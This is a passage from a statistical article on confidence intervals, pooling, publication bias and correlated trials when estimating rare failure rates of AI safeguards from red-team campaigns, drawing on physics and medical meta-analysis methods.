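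The table shows the lowest coverage of each method for expected counts up to five (own arithmetic). For the two Bayesian methods, it assumes that the analyst starts the interval at zero when the evaluation finds no failures. Otherwise the interval would always exclude zero, the true rate of a model that never fails.

| Method | Lowest coverage | Expected count where this happens | Intervals that miss are mostly |
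|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | close to 0% | just above 0 | too low |
| Uniform prior | 78% | just below 0.24 | too high |
| Likelihood | 84% | just above 1.92 | too low |
| Wilson | 84% | just below 0.18 | too high |
| Jeffreys prior | 90% | just below 0.11 | too high |
| Agresti–Coull | 96% | just below 4.5 | too high |
| Clopper–Pearson | never below 95% | – | – |

A larger campaign moves these dips to lower failure rates but does not remove them. The likelihood interval's dip is at 0.96% with 200 attempts and at 0.0096% with 20,000. A developer who improves a safeguard and then tests it more heavily may therefore get the same coverage as before.

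Agresti–Coull does surprisingly well for a repaired normal approximation, but only because its intervals are so wide.

### Errors that understate or overstate the danger

The likelihood and Wilson intervals have the same lowest coverage, but their errors have different consequences. If the true failure rate is 0.97%, for example, a developer who sees no failures in 200 attempts and uses the likelihood interval will report a ceiling of 0.96%, which is slightly too low. The developer would report the same ceiling after seeing no failures at a true rate of 1.5%, which happens in 5% of campaigns at that rate.

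If a much safer model has a true failure rate of 0.087%, about 84% of campaigns see no success, and their Wilson intervals contain the true rate. The other 16% see at least one success, and their intervals start at 0.088% or higher, so they exclude the true rate and make the model look more dangerous than it is. The upper limits of these intervals are all at least 2.8%, so this error does not mislead a regulator who relies on the upper limit into approving an unsafe model.

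Overstating danger is still a problem, because the developer may spend months reworking a safeguard that was already good enough, and a critic may cite the lower limit as proof of a minimum failure rate. After one success in 200 attempts, Wilson's lower limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,100, while the exact lower limit is only one in 7,900. Anyone who wants to prove that a safeguard fails at least a certain fraction of the time should therefore use the exact limit.

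### One-sided upper limits

A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit. The Wilson interval's dip in coverage at very low rates then disappears, because the lower limit caused it. The next table gives one-sided 95% limits and their coverage at a true rate just above campaign A's limit, where a zero count gives an upper limit below the true rate (own arithmetic). The likelihood limit uses a log-likelihood drop of 1.35, half of 1.645².

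| Method | Upper limit for A | Upper limit for B | Coverage just above A's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.49% | 3.11% | 95% |
| Uniform prior | 1.48% | 3.10% | 95% |
| Wilson | 1.33% | 2.98% | 93% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95% | 2.74% | 85% |
| Likelihood | 0.67% | 2.63% | 74% |

Clopper–Pearson keeps its guaranteed coverage, and the uniform prior gives almost the same limits. Wilson's coverage falls slightly short of the nominal level. The one-sided likelihood limit does worse than the two-sided interval because it allows a smaller drop in likelihood, which lowers the upper limit when the count is zero. If the true rate were just above 0.67%, more than a quarter of campaigns would record no successes and report an upper limit below the true rate.

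Porter considers one-sided limits less informative than two-sided intervals as descriptions of a measurement. He cites the physicists James and Roos, who warned that a result published only as an upper limit is hard to combine with other results. Publishing k and n alongside the limit avoids this problem.

### A 68% error bar after zero events

The upper limit is most likely to fall below the true rate when an evaluator follows the physicists' convention of reporting a 68% error. After zero successes in n attempts, the log-likelihood is 0.5 below its maximum at a success rate of about 0.5/n, so campaign A's result would be 0% with an upper error of 0.25%.

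This number is unsuitable as a safety bound. If the true rate were 0.25%, 61% of campaigns with 200 attempts would end without a success, since e^(−0.5) is 0.61. A model can therefore exceed the supposed bound and still produce campaign A's result more often than not. Just above this rate, the "68%" interval contains the true rate only in campaigns with exactly one success, which are 30% of campaigns (own arithmetic).

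When n attempts produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0/n, six times the 68% likelihood error. Doubling the 68% error, as one would for a normal distribution, therefore gives a limit that is too low. For 200 attempts, a reader who doubled it would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, but a model with a failure rate of 0.5% would complete 200 attempts without a failure 37% of the time.

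Barlow's comparison of likelihood errors with exact ones starts at one event, where the likelihood method gives an upper error of 1.36 and the exact method gives 2.30. He notes that for Poisson counts the likelihood method underestimates the errors on both sides, so its coverage is inevitably too low. Adding half an event to each error helps, but he finds it still less accurate than an approximation based on the Poisson variance. At zero events, adding half an event would raise campaign A's upper error only to 0.5%.

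### How defenders of the likelihood can respond

Barlow recommends keeping the likelihood but replacing the fixed log-likelihood drop of 0.5 or 1.92 with simulation. The analyst assumes a true value, simulates many experiments and finds which results are compatible with it at the chosen level. Repeating this for every possible true value, and keeping the values compatible with the observed result, gives an interval with proper coverage.

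With counts, the analyst can calculate the probabilities directly. Porter describes the procedure for a Poisson count:

1. Choose a possible expected count μ.
2. For each count k, divide the likelihood at μ by its maximum. The ratio is (μ/k)ᵏ × e^(k − μ), or simply e^(−μ) when k is zero.
3. Starting with the highest ratio, collect counts until their total probability is at least 95%.
4. Include μ in the interval if the observed count is in this collection.

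After zero successes, the interval ends at 3.09 expected events, so campaign A's upper limit rises from 0.96% to about 1.5%. Campaign B's interval becomes roughly 0.2% to 3.3% (own arithmetic). Both intervals keep the 95% guarantee. Campaign A's limit is lower than the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit of 1.83% because Clopper–Pearson reserves a 2.5% probability for an error that cannot occur after a zero count.

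Porter still prefers the Garwood interval, whose limits always move smoothly outwards as the confidence level rises. Statisticians have devised several shorter intervals that also guarantee coverage, but the limits of some can jump when the confidence level changes. With Crow and Gardner's method, they can even move inwards as the level rises. A developer would have trouble defending an upper limit that falls when a regulator asks for more confidence.

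The second response is to treat the likelihood interval as a summary of the evidence, without guaranteed coverage. After a zero count, it still consists of the rates whose likelihood is at least 1/6.8 of the maximum.

Porter makes a related distinction between describing a measurement and drawing conclusions about the true value. He says that a zero-width interval after a zero count is less of a problem than one might think, because it describes exactly what happened. Course notes from the University of Minnesota call the same interval "ridiculous" and replace it with the rule-of-three interval.

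But Porter still wants a descriptive interval to contain the true value at a stated frequency, and he advises anyone who wants to say how large the true value might be to use Bayesian methods. A claim that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time is a statement about the true value. An evaluator can reasonably publish an uncalibrated likelihood interval as a summary for other researchers, but should not label it "95% confidence" or use its upper end as a safety limit.

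### Comparing two small samples

Evaluators face a related problem when they compare two models. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one version of a model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. The completion rate doubled, but both samples are very small (own arithmetic):

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
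| Wald | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Likelihood | 8% to 61% | 30% to 85% |
| Uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |

These counts are not close to zero or ten, so the methods mostly agree to within a few percentage points. Every method gives a wide interval for each version, and the two intervals overlap.

The analyst should test the difference directly, because overlapping intervals alone do not show that it could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates that if the 20 attempts, nine of them successful, were divided at random into two groups of ten, the successes would be split at least as unevenly as three and six 37% of the time. With ten attempts each, the later version would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

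Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative for small samples. They cite Altham's 1969 result that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with priors that work against finding a difference. Here, these priors add one imaginary success to the earlier version's results and one imaginary failure to the later version's. The posterior probability that the later version has the higher completion rate is 82% under these priors and 90% under uniform priors (own arithmetic).

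In their simulations, Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models had excellent coverage at all sample sizes, while Wald intervals had far too little with few questions. They also mention Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. For the network attack, it puts the change between a fall of 12 percentage points and a rise of 60. The later version may well be better at the attack, and a cautious evaluator should allow for that, but the result does not establish an improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

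With rare failures, the same comparison requires many more attempts. Fisher's test gives p = 0.50 for campaigns A and B, and campaign B would have needed six successes instead of two for the difference to be significant. With uniform priors, the probability that campaign B's model fails more often is 88%, so the evidence is about as strong as in the network test, even though the campaigns used twenty times as many attempts. A ratio is even harder to bound. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the odds-ratio interval based on Fisher's test was infinitely wide in 17% of comparisons with ten questions per model and in 1.9% of those with 100. For campaigns A and B, the ratio of B's failure rate to A's has no finite upper limit, because A's rate could be zero.

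## Combining results and errors across campaigns

A developer may test one safeguard in several campaigns and want a single failure rate from all of them. Or the campaigns may cover different kinds of harm, and the developer wants the total. Barlow and colleagues call the first task a combination of results and the second a combination of errors. They suspect that people confuse the two because both are called "error analysis".

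Suppose two campaigns with equal numbers of attempts produce four and five successes. If both measured the same rate, the best estimate is 4.5 expected successes per campaign, with 68% likelihood errors of +1.67 and −1.34. The campaign with five successes has errors of +2.58 and −1.92 on its own, so combining the campaigns narrows the interval. If the campaigns measured two different harms, the estimated total is 9, with errors of +3.34 and −2.68. These are larger than either campaign's own errors because the uncertainties from both campaigns contribute to the total.

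### Averaging two measurements of one rate

Now suppose that two campaigns of 100 attempts each, on the same model and under the same conditions, end with one success and five. The textbook average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

p̂ = Σ wᵢp̂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

The Wald standard errors are 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points, so the first campaign gets nearly five times the weight of the second. The weighted average is 1.7%, with a 95% interval from −0.1% to 3.5%. Multiplying the likelihoods instead gives p⁶(1 − p)¹⁹⁴, the likelihood for 6 successes in 200 attempts. The estimate is then 3.0%, with a likelihood interval from 1.2% to 6.0%.

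Wald weights bias the combined estimate toward the campaign with fewer successes. Both campaigns made 100 attempts, so if they share one true rate, they are equally informative. But a low count gives a small Wald standard error, so the campaign with one success looks more precise than it is. Barlow and colleagues describe this bias in averages of physics results, where an upward fluctuation gets a larger error and therefore a smaller weight.

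For rare failures the variance is nearly p̂/n, so the inverse-variance weighted average of equally large campaigns is close to the harmonic mean of their rates, which is dominated by the lowest values. Running more campaigns doesn't remove this bias. If each campaign has ten expected successes, the average over many campaigns approaches just under nine (own arithmetic). Calculating every variance at a common rate fixes the problem, because the weights are then proportional to the numbers of attempts, and the average is again 6 of 200.

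The problem becomes extreme when a campaign has no successes. Campaign A had none, so its Wald standard error is zero and its weight is infinite. Averaging it with campaign B gives 0% with an interval of zero width, even though two of campaign B's attacks succeeded. The result would be the same if 50 had succeeded.

Averaging on the log-odds scale creates the opposite bias. The variance of the log-odds falls as successes increase, so the campaign with the higher rate gets more weight, and a campaign with no successes drops out unless the analyst adds half a success and half a failure.

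| Method | 1 of 100 and 5 of 100 | Campaigns A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Wald weights | 1.7% | 0% |
| Multiplied likelihoods | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Log-odds weights | 3.8% | undefined |
| Log-odds weights, one half added to each side | 4.1% | 0.95% |

All the figures in the table come from the same four counts (own arithmetic). For campaigns A and B, the corrected log-odds average is nearly twice the pooled rate of 2 in 400. Leaving out campaign A would double the pooled estimate to 1%. Barlow warns against the same kind of omission in his lectures when he discusses fitting a curve to a histogram. Weighting by the observed counts fails when a bin is empty, and removing the empty bins biases the fit.

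The combined likelihood interval can be wider in percentage points than the interval from a single campaign. The campaign with one success has an interval from 0.06% to 4.3% on its own, slightly narrower than the combined one, because uncertainty in percentage points grows with the estimated rate. Combining the campaigns does reduce the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, from about 75 to about 5.

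### Testing whether the campaigns agree

Multiplying likelihoods assumes a common rate. An analyst can test this assumption by comparing how well the counts fit with separate rates and with one shared rate:

T = 2 × [ Σ ln Lᵢ(p̂ᵢ) − Σ ln Lᵢ(p̂) ]

If two campaigns of 100 attempts each have one and five successes, fitting a shared rate of 3% instead of separate rates lowers the log-likelihood by 1.497. The test statistic T is twice this drop, or 2.99. By Wilks' theorem, if the campaigns share a rate, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are campaigns. The p-value is 0.08, so a test at the 5% level would not reject a common rate.

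With counts this small, the approximate p-value is only a rough guide. Fisher's exact test gives 0.21 for the same data. For campaigns A and B, T is 2.8 and the approximate p-value is 0.10, while Fisher's test gives 0.50. The exact value is so high because, when two equally large campaigns have the same true rate and produce two successes between them, both successes fall in the same campaign about half the time.

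The test also has little power. With true rates of 1% and 5% and 100 attempts per campaign, it detects the difference about half the time. With true rates of 2% and 4%, it does so only 18% of the time, and raising this to 80% would take about 1,100 attempts per campaign (own arithmetic). Barlow and colleagues accept the test as a criterion for whether a combination is reasonable, but warn against treating it as exact. For rare failures, a large T is a reason not to pool, but a small T is only a weak reason to pool. Better evidence for pooling is that the evaluators tested the same model version, with the same safeguards, against comparable attacks.

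### Adding up different harms

A common shortcut in physics can be used to estimate the errors on a total over several harms. It adds the upper errors in quadrature (taking the square root of the sum of their squares), then does the same with the lower errors. Barlow and colleagues test the shortcut on counts of four and five, which in their example come from two sources of background events in a physics experiment. The counts could equally be successful attacks in two harm categories, each tested with the same number of attempts.

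The likelihood errors are +2.35 and −1.68 for the count of four, and +2.58 and −1.92 for the count of five. Adding the upper and lower errors separately in quadrature gives +3.49 and −2.55. The correct errors are those of a single count of nine, +3.34 and −2.68, so adding in quadrature exaggerates the asymmetry.

Barlow calls the procedure "manifestly wrong" because it contradicts the central limit theorem. If every source has an upper error twice its lower error, the procedure preserves that ratio however many sources are combined, whereas the distribution of the sum should become more symmetric as more are added. The procedure does not account for cases in which one quantity is above its estimate and another is below, so that the deviations partly cancel.

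The mistake grows when an evaluator adds up counts from many categories of rare harm. For nine categories with one success each, the shortcut gives errors of +4.07 and −2.10. The correct errors are still +3.34 and −2.68, because the total is nine.

Adding the counts is correct only if every category had the same number of attempts and has equal weight in the total. Suppose the results of 1 in 100 and 5 in 100 came from two categories of harm, and 80% of real attacks belong to the first category. The overall success rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. The pooled rate of 3.0% would apply only if real attacks were split equally between the two categories.

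Profiling the likelihood gives the error on such a weighted total. For each possible overall rate, the analyst considers the pairs of category rates that would produce it and finds the highest joint likelihood among them. These maximum values form a likelihood curve for the overall rate, and the analyst reads the errors from it as usual. In this example, the result is 1.8% (+1.2, −0.7) at the 68% level (own arithmetic).

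### Reconstructing a likelihood from an error bar

An analyst needs to guess the shape of a campaign's likelihood only if the evaluators published no counts, just an estimate â with an upper error σ⁺ and a lower error σ⁻. Of the many curves that Barlow and colleagues compare, the one they find most suitable for counts is the linear-variance formula:

ln L(a) = −½ × (a − â)² / [ V + V′(a − â) ], with V = σ⁺σ⁻ and V′ = σ⁺ − σ⁻

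This is a Gaussian log-likelihood, except that the variance changes linearly with the true value a. The denominator equals σ⁺² at a = â + σ⁺ and σ⁻² at a = â − σ⁻, so the log-likelihood is ½ below its peak at both published limits. If the two errors are equal, V′ is zero and the curve is the usual parabola.

For the counts of four and five, profiling with this formula gives errors of +3.33 and −2.67 on the total, almost exactly the correct values. At the upper limit, the first category contributes 1.48 of the extra 3.33 events and the second contributes 1.85. With nine single events, the formula gives +3.27 and −2.61, still close to the correct values.

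The formula also works for combining results. It gives a common rate of 3.05% when applied to the rounded 68% errors of the campaigns with one and five successes, compared with 3.0% from the counts (our calculation). In an earlier note, Barlow tried pairs of counts that add up to ten, for which the exact average is five. For nine and one, the linear-variance formula gave 5.20, while a similar formula with a linear standard deviation gave 7.35. He points out that such an uneven split is unlikely if both counts have the same expected value, and that the compatibility test would give a warning.

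Neither combination works as written when a lower error is zero, as it is for campaign A. V is then zero, so the formula gives 0/0 at the estimate, and the equation for the combined value divides by V. Above zero, the formula reduces to −a/(2σ⁺), a straight line whose slope depends only on the upper error. If the evaluator took that error from a log-likelihood drop of ½, it is 0.5 expected events, and the line is the correct log-likelihood for a count of zero. If the evaluator used the upper end of an exact 68% interval, the error is 1.84 events, and the line is nearly four times too shallow. A reader who sees only "0%" and an upper error can't tell which method the evaluator used.

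Published errors are ambiguous in another way, because they can also describe the spread of results around a known value. For two quantities that each have errors of +2 and −1, the linear-variance formula gives a total error of +2.56 and −1.56. If the errors described spread, one standard method would give +2.64 and −1.65.

### Campaigns with different true rates

Success rates may differ between campaigns because some attackers have more skill or time than others. For example, the two firms that attacked the cyber safeguards of Opus 5 spent very different amounts of time on the task, so they probably had different underlying success rates. If the rates differ, pooling the counts estimates the average rate for the attempts made, which may be all the developer wants. But the pooled interval is too narrow to use as a forecast of what a third firm would find.

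A random-effects model is a hierarchical model that treats the campaigns as a sample from a wider population. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis*, set out the standard version, which medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. For single rates, it works with the log-odds and has two levels:

θ̂ᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²) and θᵢ ~ N(θ, τ²)

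The first level of the model describes chance variation within campaign i, where the estimated log-odds vary around the true value θᵢ with standard error sᵢ. The second level describes how the true log-odds vary between campaigns, with mean θ and standard deviation τ. Each campaign gets the weight 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). If τ is zero, these are the ordinary log-odds weights, 1/sᵢ². As τ grows, the weights become more equal.

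For the campaigns with one and five successes in 100 attempts, a common estimator puts τ at 0.87. The combined rate is 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 12%, compared with 1.2% to 6.0% if both campaigns are assumed to share one rate. The range for the true rate in a new campaign is wider, from 0.3% to 23% (own arithmetic). The 2.9% is the median rate across campaigns. The mean, which a developer needs to predict the total number of successful attacks, would be about 4%, because a few vulnerable settings raise the mean more than the median.

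These results depend on an estimate of τ from a single difference between two campaigns. The Knapp–Hartung method allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variances by replacing the factor 1.96 with one from a t-distribution. With two campaigns the factor is 12.7, and the interval runs from about 0.0001% to 99.8% (own arithmetic). *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) reports a similar problem in a small set of clinical trials, where a modified Knapp–Hartung interval was too wide to be informative. Bayesian intervals, which also use a prior for τ, were much shorter.

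### What medical researchers do with zeros

Rare events also undermine the first level of the model. Zhou and colleagues note that the standard version assumes the estimates to be independent of their standard errors, which may be false when events are rare and can bias the result. They prefer models that use the exact distribution of the counts. For single rates, this means replacing the first level by a binomial distribution, so that the likelihood becomes

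L(θ, τ) = ∏ᵢ ∫ P(kᵢ | nᵢ, p) × f(x; θ, τ²) dx, with p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

where P is the binomial probability and f is the normal density of a campaign's log-odds x. A campaign with no successes contributes (1 − p)ⁿ, averaged over the possible values of p, and needs no imaginary events.

Most medical research on this subject compares two groups of patients within each trial. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a set of campaigns that each test an old and a new model. If either group has no events, the estimated odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined. The usual fix, a continuity correction, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (events and non-events in both groups). Zhou and colleagues cite a simulation study that compared many such corrections and recommended none of them.

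Researchers routinely discard trials in which neither group had an event because they believe such trials provide no information about the difference between treatments. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* describes this practice as problematic. In one extreme example in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, on heparin for preventing non-fatal pulmonary embolism, the treatment effect was statistically significant without the zero-event trials but not when the analysis included them with one of the alternative corrections.

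In the simulations in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, random-effects models with a continuity correction could outperform mixed models based on the exact counts when there were few studies. The mixed models needed many studies and, according to earlier work the paper cites, more than about ten events in total. The paper also warns that an arbitrary correction can bias or even reverse a result, especially when the two groups differ greatly in size.

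Part of the weakness comes from how analysts fit the exact models. In *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) simulated sets of two, three or five trials with baseline risks between 0.5% and 5%, and fitted a binomial random-effects model by maximum likelihood and by Bayesian methods. One Bayesian fit used a weak prior on the treatment effect, which puts the odds ratio between 1/250 and 250 with 95% probability. This fit gave less bias and shorter intervals than maximum likelihood or a nearly flat prior, with similar coverage. They calculate that the weak prior adds the equivalent of two patients to the whole dataset, while the usual continuity correction adds two patients to every trial with a zero.

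Meta-analyses in medicine also usually combine only a few studies. Of the 37,773 meta-analyses that Günhan and colleagues took from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, 66% included five or fewer.

Günhan and colleagues' prior for τ would be hard to justify for attack success rates. It has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability below 0.98, which suits the variation of treatment effects between trials. Success rates can vary much more between campaigns than the difference between two models does, because stronger attackers may raise both models' rates together. The log-odds of 1% and 5% differ by 1.65. Günhan and colleagues do not pool the baseline risks either, but give each trial its own, with a very wide prior.

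Beta-binomial models can also use zeros without a correction, as Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, point out. Their objection to the standard version is that it ignores randomization, the random assignment of patients to the two groups within each trial. This is no drawback when estimating a single rate, but it matters when comparing two models. Take this invented example:

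| | Weak attackers | Strong attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |
| New model | 1 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

Both models fail in 1% of weak attacks and 10% of strong ones. The new model's total is almost three times as high only because that model was tested on more strong attacks. Comparing the models within each campaign, and then combining the comparisons, shows no difference.

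An evaluator with only two or three campaigns should report each campaign's counts, and add a common-rate interval if the campaigns had the same design. If the designs differed, a random-effects interval is more suitable, preferably computed for several values of τ so that readers can see how much the width depends on the assumed value.

### Campaigns that share prompts or attackers

Random-effects models still assume that the campaigns are independent, given the population they come from. Barlow and colleagues make the same assumption about their inputs and leave correlated inputs to a future paper. Safety campaigns can easily violate this assumption. For example, two firms may start from the same public collection of jailbreak prompts, or a developer may hire the same attackers twice.

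In his lectures, Barlow treats such a common influence as a separate error that shifts all the measurements together. If each of m campaigns has an independent error s and they share an error c, the variance of their average is

s²/m + c²

Suppose ten campaigns each have an independent error of 1.7 percentage points, about right for 3 successes in 100 attempts, and a shared error of 1 point. Their average has an error of 1.1 points. An analyst who overlooked the shared error would report 0.5 points. Adding more campaigns with the same shared error could not bring the true error below 1 point.

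The compatibility test cannot detect an error that the campaigns share, because the error moves all the results in the same direction and they still agree with each other. Barlow notes that when experiments share a calibration, the scatter of the data contains no information about the size of the shared error. The evaluator has to estimate it in some other way, for example by having a new team attack the same model with its own prompts.

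A shared influence can also make a comparison more precise, as when two models are tested on the same prompts. Barlow illustrates this with a cylinder whose volume and surface area both depend on its measured radius. The correct error on the ratio of volume to area is 0.62 mm, but ignoring the correlation gives 1.89 mm.

### Campaigns published because of their results

Independent researchers may be more likely to write up a jailbreak that worked than a week of failed attempts. Suppose they run many campaigns of 200 attempts each against a safeguard, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and they publish only the campaigns with at least one success. About 37% of the campaigns go unpublished, and the published ones have an average success rate of 0.79%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the published average is 0.55%, more than five times too high (own arithmetic). Pooling more of the published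 campaigns narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this bias.

If the publication rule is known, the analyst can correct for it by dividing the binomial probability by the probability of publication:

P(k | published) = P(k) / [ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ]

For a published result of 2 in 200, this correction lowers the best estimate from 1% to 0.8%. For a result of 1 in 200, the corrected likelihood is highest as p approaches zero, because a campaign published under this rule must contain at least one success, however safe the model is. The single success therefore shows that failure is possible but provides no evidence of a minimum failure rate.

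The rule that determines which studies are published is usually unknown. Zhou and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis that applies to single proportions as well as comparisons. It gives each study a hidden score, which is the sum of a constant, a multiple of the square root of the sample size, and random noise that may be correlated with the study's true effect. The study is published only if its score is positive. The analyst tries several plausible publication probabilities and re-estimates the rate for each. Each probability implies a number of missing studies. If ten published campaigns each had a 50% chance of publication, about ten others remain unpublished.

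Zhou and colleagues' method uses the exact counts and avoids continuity corrections, unlike an earlier method that linked publication to statistical significance. Their method links publication to sample size, which may suit clinical trials better than jailbreak reports, where a success in a short campaign can be newsworthy. An analyst of such reports should also try a publication rule that depends directly on k, like the one above.

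Developers have the opposite incentive. Suppose a developer commissions five campaigns of 200 attempts each on a model with a true failure rate of 1.5%, and publishes only one that found no failures, if there is one. Each campaign has a 5% chance of finding no failures, which would give a one-sided upper limit just below the true rate. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 22%. If the developer had to report all five, it could report no failures only if all 1,000 attempts found none, which would happen less than once in three million times (own arithmetic).

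## When trials are correlated

The intervals for campaigns A and B assume that the 200 attempts are independent. Trying 20 prompts ten times each provides less evidence than 200 independent attempts would, because attempts on the same prompt tend to have the same outcome.

### Why trials resemble each other

Attempts on one prompt share its wording and request, so most may succeed if the wording happens to exploit a gap in the model's training, and all may fail if the model recognises the request as harmful. Prompts built from one jailbreak template, such as a fictional story into which the attacker inserts different requests, share whatever makes the template work. Actions within one agent run depend on what happened earlier in the run. For example, an agent that has created a fake account can easily use it again.

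*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response that counted as harmful on 4 of 328 prompts, for which the exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% (own arithmetic). According to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were affected, far more than independent responses at such a low overall rate would produce.

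Wilson, exact and simple likelihood intervals all use binomial probabilities with n set to the number of attempts. Correlation makes the count vary more than the binomial allows, so more campaigns find no successes and more find many. Suppose 5% of all possible prompts always succeed and the rest never do. The true success rate is 5%, but a campaign with 20 random prompts and ten attempts on each finds no successes 36% of the time, because it includes none of the vulnerable prompts. Under the binomial formula, that probability would be 0.0035%. When a campaign finds no successes, all three methods give an upper limit below 2%, which is less than the true rate, so the exact interval's coverage guarantee no longer holds.

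### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same prompt. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are always the same. If the average success rate is p, a single attempt has variance v = p(1 − p), and two attempts on the same prompt have covariance ρv.

The variance of the number of successes in m attempts on one prompt is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

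Var(successes) = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With J independently chosen prompts and m attempts on each, the variance of the overall rate is

Var(p̂) = v/(Jm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the binomial variance for Jm independent attempts, and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the rate equally well.

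The beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own success probability, shows what this means in practice. Take a beta distribution with parameters α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average success rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 30% of prompts succeed less than 1% of the time and about 8% succeed more than 30% of the time. In this model the covariance between two attempts on one prompt equals the variance of the success probabilities across prompts, which is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). The correlation is therefore

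ρ = 1/(α + β + 1) = 1/5.4 = 0.185

An evaluator who makes 50 attempts on each of 159 prompts has 7,950 attempts and a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.185, or 10.1, so the effective sample size is about 790. As the number of attempts per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches J/ρ, which is 159/0.185, or about 860.

| Attempts per prompt | Total attempts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
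|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 1 | 159 |
| 5 | 795 | 1.7 | 457 |
| 10 | 1,590 | 2.7 | 596 |
| 50 | 7,950 | 10.1 | 789 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 859 |

Going from 10 to 50 attempts per prompt takes 6,360 more attempts but adds only as much information as 193 new prompts tried once each. If the observed rate is 9.1%, treating all 7,950 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 8.5% to 9.7%. Using the effective sample size instead gives 7.3% to 11.3%. The narrower interval would contain the true rate only about 46% of the time (own arithmetic).

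The ceiling applies only to conclusions about prompts in general, not to the 159 tested prompts.

### How strong the correlation is

Several studies have measured the correlation between repeated answers, though none measured attacks. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times. On the VerifyBench dataset, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model. Unlimited ratings from the model whose ratings were least correlated would have been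 equivalent to only 1.99.

Correlations this high are impossible when every prompt has a low success rate. If no prompt succeeds more often than a rate c, the correlation between attempts on one prompt can't exceed (c − p)/(1 − p), which is slightly less than c (own arithmetic). In the computer-use test of Opus 5, the one vulnerable scenario had a success rate of 5.5%, and the estimated correlation is 0.05. The effect on precision also depends on the number of attempts per scenario. With 200 attempts each, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 11, so the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 250 independent ones (own arithmetic).

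The design effect applies to estimates of a single model's rate. *Who Gets Named* points out that when models are compared on the same prompts, widening the error bar would correct in the wrong direction.

### Simulations with grouped trials

Bowyer and colleagues repeated their coverage simulation with questions in groups of five, using datasets of 10, 30, 100 or 300 questions (2, 6, 20 or 60 groups). Each simulated model's success rate varied from group to group. The amount of variation was random, and the intraclass correlation averaged about 0.6 (own arithmetic).

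Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and the other methods that ignore the groups had poor coverage. So did clustered standard errors in small datasets, although Miller recommends them for grouped data. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at all four dataset sizes, but it had an advantage because its priors matched the distributions that generated the data. In separate tests with mismatched priors, Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as that of normal-approximation methods.

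Clustered standard errors fail with few groups because they estimate the variation between groups from those groups alone. With two groups, the estimate depends only on the difference between them. The formula then gives about half the correct variance on average, and the multiplier for a 95% interval should be 12.7 instead of 1.96, from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom (own arithmetic). If both groups happen to have the same success rate, the estimated variation between them is zero.

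Anglin showed in June 2026 that binomial intervals need two adjustments when trials are correlated. She simulated a text classifier with 90% accuracy, tested on texts from 5 to 50 people. With about 30 texts per person and a correlation of about 0.11, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time. This is close to the 66% expected from a design effect of 4.2, which makes the correct standard error about twice the assumed one (own arithmetic).

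The first adjustment replaces n with the effective sample size. The second accounts for the small number of groups:

n* = n(effective) × (1.96/t)²

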